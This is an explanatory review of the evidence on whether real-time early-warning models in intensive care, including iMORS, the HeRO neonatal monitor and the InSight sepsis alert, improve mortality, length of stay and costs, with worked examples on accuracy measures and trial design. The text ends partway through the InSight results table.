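# Do real-time early-warning models reduce deaths, length of stay and costs in intensive care? The evidence from deployed systems

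## What early-warning models do in intensive care and how benefit is measured

An early-warning model is a rule, statistical model or machine-learning model that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of a bad event in the coming hours. Hospitals use these models to warn staff of cardiac arrest, death and sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Many of the models run in intensive care units (ICUs), which have the sickest patients and collect the most data on each one. Developers have shown many times that the models can predict these events, but far fewer studies have tested whether using them reduces deaths, length of stay or costs.

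An intensive care unit (ICU) cares for people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has more nurses per patient than an ordinary ward, monitors patients continuously, and can support failing organs with treatments such as ventilators for the lungs, dialysis for the kidneys and drug infusions to maintain blood pressure. Some ICUs offer little more than oxygen and closer nursing, so a result from a large university ICU may not apply to a small one.

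### What staff already see

Intensive care units record a large amount of data about each patient. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen saturation. Nurses record temperature and a score for level of consciousness, the laboratory reports blood results (many of them only once a day), and doctors, nurses and radiologists write notes and reports. *Volume of Clinical Information Generated in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) describes a study by Manor-Shulman, Beyene and Frndova, who counted the items that staff documented in a children's ICU. They found 1,165 items per patient per day in 2000 and 1,471 in 2005, with a median of 1,348 over the six years.

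The basic case for early-warning software is that nobody can keep 1,300 items of information a day in mind for each patient. But ICU staff already work close to their patients, which weakens that case. *Where internal medical patients receive intensive interventions* describes an Israeli hospital where the ICU has one member of the nursing staff for every two patients, compared with one for every nine to twelve on the general wards. The ICU monitors feed a central station with its own alarms, and staff can see every patient directly.

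A warning is far more likely to give staff new information on a general ward than in intensive care. Ward staff usually take vital signs every four to eight hours, according to *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*. In *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which surgical patients wore monitors whose readings the staff could not see. Nurses checking every four hours missed prolonged low blood pressure in half of the patients who had it, and more than 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

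Khanna and colleagues then tested giving nurses those readings, with alerts to their phones. Over 48 hours, the median time at low oxygen fell from about 104 minutes to 71. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not clearly change, and neither did ICU transfers or deaths, although the trial, with 798 patients and 11 deaths, was too small to determine whether alerts affect mortality. So even on a ward, where an alert often tells the nurse something new, the information may not improve outcomes. The same alert is less likely to help in an ICU, because the nurse has probably already seen the falling number. A model can still add something there by detecting a pattern across many measurements, none of them alarming alone.

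### From measurements to an alert

*Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* (Lim, Gim and colleagues, 2024) describes iMORS, a model from Seoul National University Hospital that estimates the risk that an ICU patient will die within 24 hours. Whenever a new measurement arrives, the software assembles a row of numbers containing nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results and the patient's age. If the laboratory has not repeated a test, the software reuses the last value; if no value exists yet, it fills in a median. It then adds three elapsed times, measured from the last vital sign, the last laboratory result and admission to the ICU.

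Four models each turn that row and the data before it into a score, and iMORS averages the four scores. Three of the models are large collections of small decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth is a neural network built for sequences. The developers trained the models on past records, marking the last 24 hours before a death as positive and all the hours of survivors as negative.

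The five inputs that most influenced the score were two of the three clocks, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure and the movement part of the consciousness score. Staff tend to measure more often when they are worried, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict may come from the staff's own concern. Lim and colleagues did not test this, but it affects how much an alert can add to what staff already suspect.

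Models need not update every hour. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) recalculate risk only once a day, reasoning that many laboratory values arrive at most daily and that fewer updates mean fewer alerts. Their model summarises each day in 131 features, such as the lowest, highest and median value of a measurement.

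To include text, Jandoubi and Akhloufi (2026), in *MultiCardioNet*, use a language model to convert each radiology report into a list of numbers, which they combine with vital signs and laboratory values. They exclude discharge summaries because doctors write them at the end of the stay, when the text can reveal the outcome. Their model predicts early death or the start of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians decide when to start vasopressors, so the model partly predicts what they are about to do anyway.

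The simplest way to use a score is to display it on a screen, with no message and no required response. A hospital can also set up an alert, a message or call that goes out when the score crosses a threshold. BEACON, a system at Bern University Hospital described in *A global log for medical AI* (2025), uses the alert approach. It estimates the probability of circulatory and of respiratory failure, and compares each with a fixed threshold to produce a yes or no. Britsch and colleagues instead use two thresholds to sort patients into low, intermediate and high risk. People have to choose where to set a threshold, because the score and the mathematics don't determine it. A lower threshold catches more patients but also sends more false alerts.

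### Measuring accuracy

Four measures describe how well a model predicts an event. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom an alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom no alert fires. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. It does not depend on an alert threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect.

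Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop the condition, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Develop the condition | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. More than two alerts in three are false, from a model that sounds good on both of its headline figures. With *p* for the share of patients who develop the condition, the general formula is:

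positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

Under this formula, positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients develop it, the same model gives 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to about 7%, even though sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged.

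Results from published ICU models match the arithmetic and show that AUROC alone is a poor guide to the alerts nurses will receive. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for an event with a prevalence of 2.8%. At the threshold its developers chose, the model has a specificity of 97.7%, but it detects only 26.6% of events and produces about three false alerts for every true one. Jandoubi and Akhloufi cite a cardiac-arrest model with an AUROC of 0.881 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.104. That area is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

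iMORS has one of the highest AUROCs for a model of this kind. On later patients from the Seoul hospital it reached 0.964. On three outside databases, one from a Boston hospital, one from 208 American hospitals and one from Amsterdam, it scored 0.890, 0.886 and 0.870. The National Early Warning Score, a points system that many hospitals use on wards, managed 0.866 in Seoul and between 0.746 and 0.819 elsewhere. Keeping most of its accuracy in other countries is a real achievement, since many ICU models never face outside data at all.

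The model may perform worse at the bedside. The positive examples were hours within a day of death and the negative ones came from patients who survived, so the data left out the earlier hours of patients who went on to die. A live system has to score those hours too, and they are probably among the hardest to classify. The developers also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. The model's calibration was imperfect, and it tended to underestimate the risk of death.

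The alert count may be more informative than the AUROC. At a sensitivity of 89%, iMORS would have produced 2.3 alerts per bed per day in Seoul, or about 47 a day in a 20-bed unit. Of the 9,559 ICU stays in the hospital's test data, 137 ended in a death that counted as an outcome. On the external data, the alert rate was two to four times as high. Lim and colleagues consider the rate acceptable and unlikely to cause alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alerts after many false ones, but this is a guess because no staff received the alerts.

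All of the testing used old records. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future studies to determine whether predicting death in the ICU improves outcomes. Economists have also built a cost-utility model around a system of this type, so the lack of evidence on outcomes matters for costs as well as deaths.

iMORS is typical in this respect. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for the ICU that appeared between mid-2020 and mid-2024. Only 25 of them, or 2%, put a model into a clinical setting, and 15 of those evaluated its effectiveness. Predicting death was the most common aim among the studies that stayed on the computer, with 403 of them. Among the 25 that reached the clinic, not one model predicted death. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025),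 in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, looked across 34 systematic reviews and found much the same imbalance: plenty of AUROCs, little on calibration or clinical usefulness.

Newer models have brought little improvement. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) adds the ECG waveform to routine data and reports an AUROC of 0.901 for death within a day, against 0.893 without the waveform, a difference that could be due to chance. Routine data may already contain most of the available predictive information, at least for short-term death.

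### From an alert to a life saved

In the example of 1,000 patients and 40 true alerts, suppose staff are already treating half of the 40 patients when the alert arrives. The alert could lead to earlier treatment for the other 20. If staff act on half of those alerts, 10 patients are treated earlier, and if that lowers their risk of death by 3 percentage points, 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 lives are saved per 1,000 patients. The number needed to treat, here the number of patients a hospital must monitor for one more to survive, is about 3,300. Staff would receive about 450 alerts while monitoring that many patients.

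These inputs are illustrative, and no study supplied them. The structure is what counts, because the links multiply:

lives saved = patients × share with the condition × sensitivity × share not yet treated × share acted on × fall in the risk of death

A better algorithm directly improves only one of these factors. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the lives saved in the example from 0.3 to 0.375 per 1,000. If staff instead acted on every alert that was news to them, and treatment lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, the original model would save 2 lives per 1,000, more than six times as many as before. The largest gains depend on what staff do and whether an effective treatment exists, and developers can't measure either from old records.

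Some of the links are hard to observe even in a live trial. Khanna and colleagues planned to grade how strongly nurses responded to the alerts, but had to drop the analysis because bedside actions were too poorly documented. Researchers often resort to process measures, which record what staff do, such as how soon they give antibiotics. A change in a process measure shows that the alerts affected care, but not that patients benefited.

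The chain also leaves out some harms and benefits. An alert can pull a nurse away from another patient or prompt unnecessary antibiotics. It might also help in other ways, for example by starting an earlier conversation with the family about the goals of care.

A trial must be very large to detect a small reduction in deaths. If 10% of patients in a unit die, a conventional trial would need about 16 million patients in each group to reliably detect a benefit of 0.3 lives saved per 1,000 patients, and about 350,000 in each group to detect a benefit of 2 per 1,000. ICU trials are far smaller than this, so a trial that finds no difference in deaths has usually not ruled out a small benefit.

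The same arithmetic can help check whether large reported benefits are plausible. In a population like the one above, a reduction of 20 deaths per 1,000 would imply that the alerts saved half the patients they correctly identified, including those whom staff were already treating. That could happen only if the treatment were very effective or care before the alerts had been very poor. Otherwise, something besides the alerts has changed, and how easily that can happen depends on the study's design.

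### Comparing patients with and without the alert

The strongest design randomises individual patients to have their alerts shown to staff or withheld. With enough patients, the two groups are alike in everything else, including factors nobody measured. Contamination can weaken this design. The same nurses and doctors look after both groups, so if they learn from the alerts to spot trouble earlier, patients without alerts also benefit and the difference between the groups shrinks. Staff also know which patients have the system, which can bias any outcome that depends on judgement.

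A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole units or wards, which reduces contamination but leaves far fewer clusters to randomise than there are patients. With four or six units, one unusually good team can skew the result. Patients in the same unit also tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information and the trial needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. The number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per cluster and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

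Khanna and colleagues had only two wards, so they switched each one between alerts and ordinary care every four weeks for a year, which let each ward serve as its own comparison. Patients in the ordinary-care periods wore the same device with its screen covered and its alarms off except for extreme readings. This is a good design because it measures both groups in the same way.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the system, and the units switch to it one after another in random order. Hospitals like the design because every unit eventually gets the system. However, the periods with alerts come mostly later in the study than those without. If care is improving anyway, or a milder winter follows a bad one, the resulting improvement will look like an effect of the alerts unless the analysis models the trend over time correctly.

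Without randomisation, researchers can still compare patients who had the alert with concurrent controls, who were treated over the same period without it. Selection can still bias this comparison, because the patients or units that got the system were usually chosen for a reason. Statistical matching can balance only the characteristics that the hospital recorded.

Concurrent controls may still come mostly from a different part of the study period than the monitored patients. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* compares 1,450 continuously monitored patients with 6,521 contemporaneous controls from 2018 and 2019. About 90% of the monitored patients but only 21% of the controls came from the first nine months of 2018. Matching removed most of that gap but excluded more than two thirds of the controls.

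Before-and-after studies are the weakest of the common designs and the easiest to run. They compare patients treated before the system was switched on with patients treated afterwards, so the measured effect includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as new staff, new guidelines or a pandemic. Hospitals also tend to buy a system after an unusually bad year, and results often improve after such a year even without a new system.

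A sepsis alert can lower measured sepsis mortality without preventing any deaths if it leads staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a year and 20 of those patients die. An alert then leads staff to diagnose 50 milder cases as well, and 2 of those patients die, as they would have without the alert. Sepsis mortality falls from 20% to about 15%, but no patient is better off. This problem can arise in any study that counts deaths only among diagnosed patients if the alert can change who gets the diagnosis. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids it.

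### Why length of stay is hard to read

Length of stay, in the ICU or in the hospital, can be measured for every patient and matters because beds are expensive, but a shorter stay can reflect either a faster recovery or an earlier death. *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial*, the analysis plan for a Brazilian trial of remote ICU support, points out that the length of an ICU stay combines the time to leaving alive with the time to death. Saving a life often lengthens the stay, because the patients whom alerts rescue are very ill.

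In a hypothetical group of 100 ICU patients, 20 die on day 3 and 80 leave on day 8. With an alert, four of the 20 survive and leave on day 20.

| Mean ICU stay in days | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Survivors only | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| All patients, each death counted as 30 days | 12.4 | 12.0 |

In this example, the system saves four patients but looks like a failure because the average length of stay across all patients rises. Averaging over survivors only does not fix this, because the four rescued patients now count as survivors and raise that average too. Conversely, a system that caused four deaths would appear to free up beds.

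Patients who die in hospital have no time to discharge, so the analyst has to decide what value to use for them. Trial statisticians call this problem truncation due to death. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* illustrates it with a trial in which 19.2% of the treated patients and 25.0% of the controls had died by day 28.

One answer is to treat a death as a long and undesirable stay, as in the table's last row. *Racial Disparities in Length of Stay Among Severely Ill Patients* assigns each patient who died the 95th percentile of stays. The result no longer measures bed use, so it is of little help to a hospital manager. The same study also estimates the difference among patients who would have survived in either group. That is a cleaner comparison, but nobody can identify those patients, and the estimate rests on assumptions about them.

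The Brazilian plan uses a third method in a secondary analysis. It treats death as a competing event and uses hazard ratios (the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other) to compare how quickly patients leave alive.

Specialists have not agreed on one method for comparing length of stay when some patients die. Bahti, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, asked a panel of 31 statisticians, clinicians, trialists, former patients and relatives what a good method should offer. The panel agreed on accuracy, ease of interpretation, clinical relevance and relevance to patients, but was not asked to choose a method. Most studies of early-warning models report a mean or median stay. That figure is easiest to interpret when death rates are nearly equal in the two groups, and a shorter stay means little unless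 the death rate is also reported. Cost comparisons have the same problem, because much of the cost of intensive care builds up by the day.

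## Heart-rate monitoring of premature infants: the HeRO trial

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reported that fewer premature infants died when staff could see HeRO, a score that estimates the risk of sepsis from the heartbeat alone. All the infants had a very low birth weight (less than 1,500 grams). Such infants spend about two months in a neonatal (newborn) ICU, and about a quarter of those in the trial developed proven sepsis.

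Sepsis is hard to spot early in premature infants. The first signs may be only slightly poorer feeding or extra pauses in breathing, which are common in these infants even without sepsis, and the illness is often severe by the time it is obvious. Staff are therefore more likely to learn something new from a warning here than in an adult ICU, and they can immediately start an effective treatment, antibiotics.

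### How the score works

A healthy infant's heart rate rises and falls constantly. In the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, the heart rate often varies less and shows brief slowings. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* (Sullivan and Fairchild, 2024) attributes the slowings at least partly to the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. When bacteria invade, the nerve fires and releases a chemical that makes immune cells produce fewer inflammatory molecules. The slowings are probably a side effect of this response. In mice, injected bacteria set off repeated slowings, and atropine, a drug that blocks the nerve's effect on the heart, stopped them.

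This pattern isn't easy to see on an ordinary monitor. In the trial, the infants' average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute around the time of diagnosis, while the HeRO score rose visibly.

The usual measure of variability, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, cannot capture the pattern alone, because a flat heart rate lowers it but the slowings raise it again. HeRO therefore combines it with two other measures. Sample asymmetry compares how far the intervals rise above their typical value with how far they fall below it, so a run of slowings, which lengthen the intervals, skews the result. Sample entropy measures irregularity and is low when the record is repetitive. It is calculated from how often pairs of short stretches of the record that match still match one beat later.

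A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, converts these measures into the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. The screen shows that risk as a multiple of the average, so a score of 4 means four times the average risk. The score updates every hour, and a graph shows its values over the past five days.

A high score can still mean a low risk. The score is a multiple of the average risk, which was 0.62% in any 24 hours in the trial, so a score of 4 corresponds to about 2.5%. The score also misses many infections. *Monitoring of heart rate characteristics to detect neonatal sepsis* (Rio, Ramelet and colleagues, 2022) compared 59 infected infants in Lausanne with 123 similar infants without infection. The score exceeded 2 in 53% of the infected infants in the two days before the blood test that confirmed the infection, and in about a fifth of the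 others over the same days of life. Sensitivity was 76% in infants born before 28 weeks of pregnancy but only 25% in those born after 32 weeks.

### The trial

Between April 2004 and May 2010, nine neonatal ICUs in the United States randomised 3,003 infants, at an average age of about four days. Every infant had a HeRO monitor as well as the usual equipment. The monitor displayed the score for half of the infants and recorded but hid it for the other half. The analysis covers 2,989 infants.

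Staff were taught to examine the infant and consider blood tests when the score rose, but the protocol did not require any action. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (2022), an account by the trial's leaders, stresses that there were "no alerts, alarms, thresholds, or mandated actions". HeRO was a passive display, like some of the adult systems discussed later.

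| Outcome | Score hidden | Score displayed | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 10.2% | 8.1% | 0.04 |
| Days on the ventilator | 13.0 | 12.9 | 0.91 |
| Days in the neonatal ICU | 58.7 | 59.6 | 0.47 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.0 | 15.7 | 0.31 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if displaying the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. There were 152 deaths with the score hidden and 122 with it displayed. The hazard ratio was 0.78, meaning the rate of death was 22% lower with the score displayed. The number needed to treat was 48, or an estimated one death prevented for every 48 infants whose score was displayed.

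Infants under 1,000 grams accounted for 85% of the deaths. In this group, mortality was 17.6% without the display and 13.2% with it. Heavier infants showed no benefit, but too few of them died to establish whether the effect differed between the two weight groups (p = 0.22).

### How much weight the deaths can bear

The primary outcome, the result by which the designers had chosen to judge the trial, was the number of days alive and off the ventilator. The difference of 2.3 days was not statistically significant. Death was one of four secondary outcomes.

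The trial's registry entry, *Impact of Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring in Neonates*, also lists ventilator-free days as the primary outcome and mortality as a secondary one. Moorman and colleagues had based the sample size on ventilator-free days, estimating that 3,000 infants would be enough to detect a gain of 2.0 days. There is no sign that they swapped the outcomes after seeing the data, but they did shift the emphasis to mortality in their title and conclusion.

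The gain was larger than 2.0 days but was not statistically significant, because the infants' outcomes varied far more than the plan allowed for. A trial of 3,000 infants has the planned 90% chance of detecting a two-day gain only if the standard deviation is about 17 days. It was actually about 36 days, so the trial would have needed roughly 14,000 infants for the same chance.

The primary outcome also includes deaths. Time on the ventilator was nearly identical in the two groups, so almost all of the 2.3-day difference came from more infants surviving. The primary outcome is therefore consistent with the mortality result but doesn't independently support it, because it largely measures the same difference in deaths, with more noise.

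The trial compared five outcomes, so the p value of 0.04 for deaths is weaker evidence than it would be if deaths were the only outcome. If the display had no effect on any of the five and they were independent, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true chance is lower because the outcomes overlap, and death is an obvious outcome to measure, but 0.04 is still only just below the threshold. A safety board reviewed the data after every 300 infants, and the difference in deaths came close to the threshold for stopping the trial early but never crossed it.

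Koppens, Onland and colleagues (2023), in *Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring for Late-Onset Sepsis in Preterm Infants*, reviewed the published studies of such monitors. They rated the trial's risk of bias as high because it did not correct for multiple testing and because staff may have been biased in how they treated infants and assessed outcomes. For the reduction in deaths, they give a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 4.14 percentage points, which corresponds to a number needed to treat of between 24 and 10,000. On a simple comparison of the two death rates, one more death in the display group would have raised the p value above 0.05.

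Staff knew which infants had the display, and they may have watched those infants more closely for reasons unrelated to the score. The same staff cared for both groups, so contamination could have biased the result in the other direction.

The best argument for a real effect is that deaths fell mainly among infants with sepsis, which the score is meant to detect early. Moorman and colleagues found that, among infants with proven sepsis, 16.1% died within 30 days of the first episode when the score was hidden from staff, against 10.0% when staff could see it (p = 0.01). There were 61 such deaths in the first group and 36 in the second, a difference of 25, out of 30 fewer deaths in the whole trial. Deaths from all other causes or at other times were nearly equal, at 91 and 86.

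Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013), in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, later analysed the same infants with a somewhat different count of infections. Among infants with an infection, mortality within 30 days was 19.6% without the display and 11.8% with it. They found no significant reduction among infants without an infection. The often-repeated claim that HeRO cuts deaths from sepsis by 40% comes from this analysis, which is not an independent replication of the original finding because it uses the same deaths.

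Comparing deaths only among infected infants can mislead if a monitor prompts staff to diagnose milder cases. Staff took about 10% more blood cultures from infants with the display (1.8 a month against 1.6), but they did not find more sepsis. Of the 1,500 infants with the display, 358 had a proven case, compared with 379 of the 1,489 without it. Extra mild diagnoses are therefore unlikely to explain the lower mortality.

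The size of the effect is harder to believe. Staff took slightly more cultures and gave antibiotics for about as long as before, yet deaths after infection fell by nearly 40%. If the score flags only about half of infections, as in Lausanne, the display would have had to prevent roughly 70% of the deaths among flagged infants. For the most premature infants, where the score is more sensitive, it would be closer to 50%. Starting antibiotics hours sooner could make a large difference in an infection that can kill within a day, but nobody measured how much sooner treatment began. Moorman and colleagues say they could not measure this because nobody can know when an infant's sepsis started.

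Results that barely reach significance also tend to overstate the true effect. The trial gives good reason to think the display might save lives, but only weak evidence that it cuts deaths by as much as a fifth.

### What the monitor costs

King, Carlo and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival*, used the trial's records to estimate costs over the first 120 days. They assigned a price to each day because they did not have the infants' bills. Between the second and fourth weeks of life, for example, the price was about $3,560 a day with a ventilator and $1,160 without one. They added $3.25 a day for leasing the monitor. All amounts are in 2021 dollars.

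| | Score hidden | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Median stay in the neonatal ICU | 59 days | 60 days |
| Mean cost per infant | $108,066 | $108,834 |

The monitor accounted for $208 of the $768 difference in mean cost. Most of the rest came from extra days in the unit, which King and colleagues attribute to the higher survival. Because survivors stay longer, a system that saves lives may not reduce costs and may even increase them.

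Dividing the extra cost by the gain in survival gives $34,720 per life saved. This figure is uncertain because the differences in stay and cost were well within the range of chance. To gauge the uncertainty, King and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples from the trial's infants and repeated the calculation on each. The display improved survival in 98% of samples and lowered costs in 39%. The 95th percentile was $449,291 per life saved. Even that would be a modest price for an infant who may live for decades, provided that the reduction in deaths is real. The analysis leaves out staff training, costs to parents and any later care that survivors need. On later care, King and colleagues cite follow-up of the smallest infants, in which survivors had similar rates of neurodevelopmental impairment in the two groups.

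They also calculate that a 20-bed unit would make a profit of $55,209 a year by using HeRO, because it could bill insurers for the additional days. Insurers would bear that cost. The calculation assumes that they pay the hospital's list charges in full, which American insurers rarely do.

King is an employee and shareholder of Medical Predictive Science Corporation, which makes HeRO. The company supplied the lease price used in the cost analysis and paid the publication fee, and the other three authors had worked on the trial. For the original trial, the company provided the monitors and the data-collection software, and its staff later corrected the database when a hospital or the trials office asked them to in writing. Moorman and one co-author held shares in the company. The trial did have safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health also funded it, an independent statistician analysed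 the data, and the University of Virginia's trials office checked every death against the medical record. The company's involvement is a bigger concern for the cost analysis, which depends on many choices about what to count, than for the number of deaths.

### Rotterdam

The most informative later study, *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022), comes from the Sophia Children's Hospital in Rotterdam. It compared 515 infants born before 32 weeks and admitted in 2016 and 2017 with 620 admitted between January 2018 and June 2020, after the hospital began showing staff the HeRO score.

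The hospital used the score alongside blood tests and clinical signs. Kurul and colleagues note that in an earlier group of 2,384 infants, more than 90% of raised scores were unrelated to sepsis. Under the Rotterdam guideline, when a score rose more than 2 points above an infant's baseline, doctors could order blood tests for three markers of inflammation, with results usually within 90 minutes. If the markers were high, they took a blood culture and started antibiotics. If an infant clearly looked septic, they started antibiotics immediately.

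Overall mortality hardly changed, falling from 12.0% to 11.3% (p = 0.70). Deaths within ten days of a blood culture fell from 10.3% of episodes to just under 8%, a drop that could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). Infants with sepsis had less organ failure, both before and after the culture (p = 0.01), and severe shortages of blood platelets became less common. The typical infant had three blood tests for inflammation instead of one, but no more cultures or days of antibiotics.

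The Rotterdam results, which King and colleagues cite as some evidence that the trial's findings still apply, offer only weak support. The study was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of the size the trial reported, since its data are compatible with anything from about 4.5 fewer deaths per 100 infants to 3 more. It was also a before-and-after study, and in January 2020 the hospital began treating some suspected sepsis with pentoxifylline, a drug that dampens inflammation. Leaving out the last six months, when the drug was in use, made little difference, but adjusting for wider trends in treatment slightly reduced the estimated effect on deaths. The hospital introduced the score and the blood tests together, so the study can't separate their effects. Much of any benefit may have come from the tests, by keeping false signals from leading to unnecessary antibiotics.

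### No second trial

No second randomised trial of the HeRO display appears to exist as of 2026. Koppens and colleagues found only the original trial, concluded that the evidence did not justify using the monitor in routine care, and called for a large international trial. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis*, which HeRO's developers published in December 2025, still relies on the original trial of 3,003 infants for evidence of benefit.

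The registry classes *Integrated Predictive Monitoring for Sepsis and Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, a study of 144 infants at the University of Virginia, as observational, although its official title includes the words "pilot randomized clinical trial". According to the study's description, researchers reviewed charts and built computer models "behind the scenes", so it does not appear to be a second trial.

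The developers have instead concentrated on better prediction. Their newer score, POWS, adds blood oxygen to heart rate. Their current federal grant, described in NIH's *Predictive informatics monitoring in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2024), runs until April 2027 and funds new algorithms and data sharing. Its aims do not include a new trial. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (2026) tests POWS on past records and describes showing the score to staff in real time as a future step. Sullivan and Fairchild themselves argue that new systems of this kind need randomised trials.

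### Infection and care since 2010

Infection rates have probably fallen in many American units since the trial, in which about 25% of infants had proven sepsis. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* (2024) reports that up to 15% of infants with very low birth weight develop late-onset sepsis, which begins after the first three days of life. It gives the average risk in any 24 hours as 0.25%, compared with 0.62% in the trial. Differences in definitions and hospitals may explain part of the gap. *Apnea, Intermittent Hypoxemia, and Bradycardia Events Predict Late-Onset Sepsis* (2024) also reports a rate of up to 15%, for infants born before 29 weeks.

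The decline has not happened everywhere. In Rotterdam there were 302 infections with a positive blood culture among 1,135 infants, or about 27 per 100, not far below the trial's 33 per 100.

Where infections are rarer, the display can prevent fewer deaths. If it still lowers mortality after infection by 6.1 percentage points, as in the 2011 report, a unit would have to monitor about 65 infants to prevent one death after infection when 25% of infants are infected, and about 110 when 15% are. King and colleagues tested a related change, a 20% fall in baseline mortality, which raised the cost per life saved to $43,400. They also acknowledge that doctors now use ventilators differently, which may have changed how sepsis appears and how infants respond to it.

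When infections are rarer, there are also more false signals for each true one. With the Lausanne sensitivity and specificity and the trial's average risk, counting any score above 2 in a two-day period as a signal would give about 30 false signals for every true one. At a daily risk of 0.25%, it would give about 80.

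## Sepsis alerts in two San Francisco ICUs: the 142-patient trial

The HeRO monitor displayed a score that staff had to notice for themselves. InSight, a sepsis algorithm for adults from the Californian company Dascena, triggers a phone call to the nurse in charge of the shift when its score crosses a threshold. From December 2016 to February 2017, Dascena and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested InSight in two ICUs with 32 beds between them. They reported that patients monitored by InSight left hospital almost three days sooner and were less than half as likely to die.

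The result attracted attention because earlier ICU trials of rule-based sepsis alerts, led by Hooper and by Semler, had found no clear benefit. Sharma, Taweesedt and Surani (2021) cite the trial in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* as evidence that machine learning improves ICU outcomes, but their table lists 92 patients instead of 142.

### From vital signs to a phone call

InSight needs only the patient's age and six vital signs: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and blood oxygen saturation. It can also use some laboratory results, such as blood pH and glucose, when available. Every hour it turns the levels and trends of these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of severe sepsis, an older term for what doctors now call sepsis.

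In the trial, a score above 80 triggered the call. The caller gave no advice on treatment. The charge nurse went to the bedside, checked the vital signs, notes and laboratory results, and decided whether the patient might have an infection. If the nurse suspected one, a doctor examined the patient and could order UCSF's standard package of sepsis tests and treatments.

The hospital's existing sepsis detector also monitored patients in both groups. It uses fixed cut-offs to detect signs of organ failure together with the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which are an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate or white blood cell count. The trial therefore measured what InSight added to an alert that staff already had.

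Among the trial's patients, InSight reached an AUROC of 0.952, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. These figures overstate its performance because the definition of severe sepsis partly relied on the algorithm's own inputs. The investigators counted a patient as having severe sepsis once two SIRS criteria and two signs of organ failure appeared within the same hour, and three of the four SIRS criteria are vital signs that InSight reads. The figures also measure how well InSight detected sepsis, not how many hours ahead it predicted it. The investigators did not report how many calls the nurses received or how many were false.

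### The results

The trial enrolled every adult admitted to the two units and randomised them individually. The published p values are all one-tailed. The author calculated the two-sided values in the last column from the published figures.

| Outcome | Without InSight (75 patients) | With InSight (67 patients) | Published p, one-tailed | Two-sided p (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
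| Mean hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Mean ICU stay | 8.40 days | 6.31 days | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| Deaths in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) | 0.018 | 0.04, or 0.06 by Fisher's exact test |

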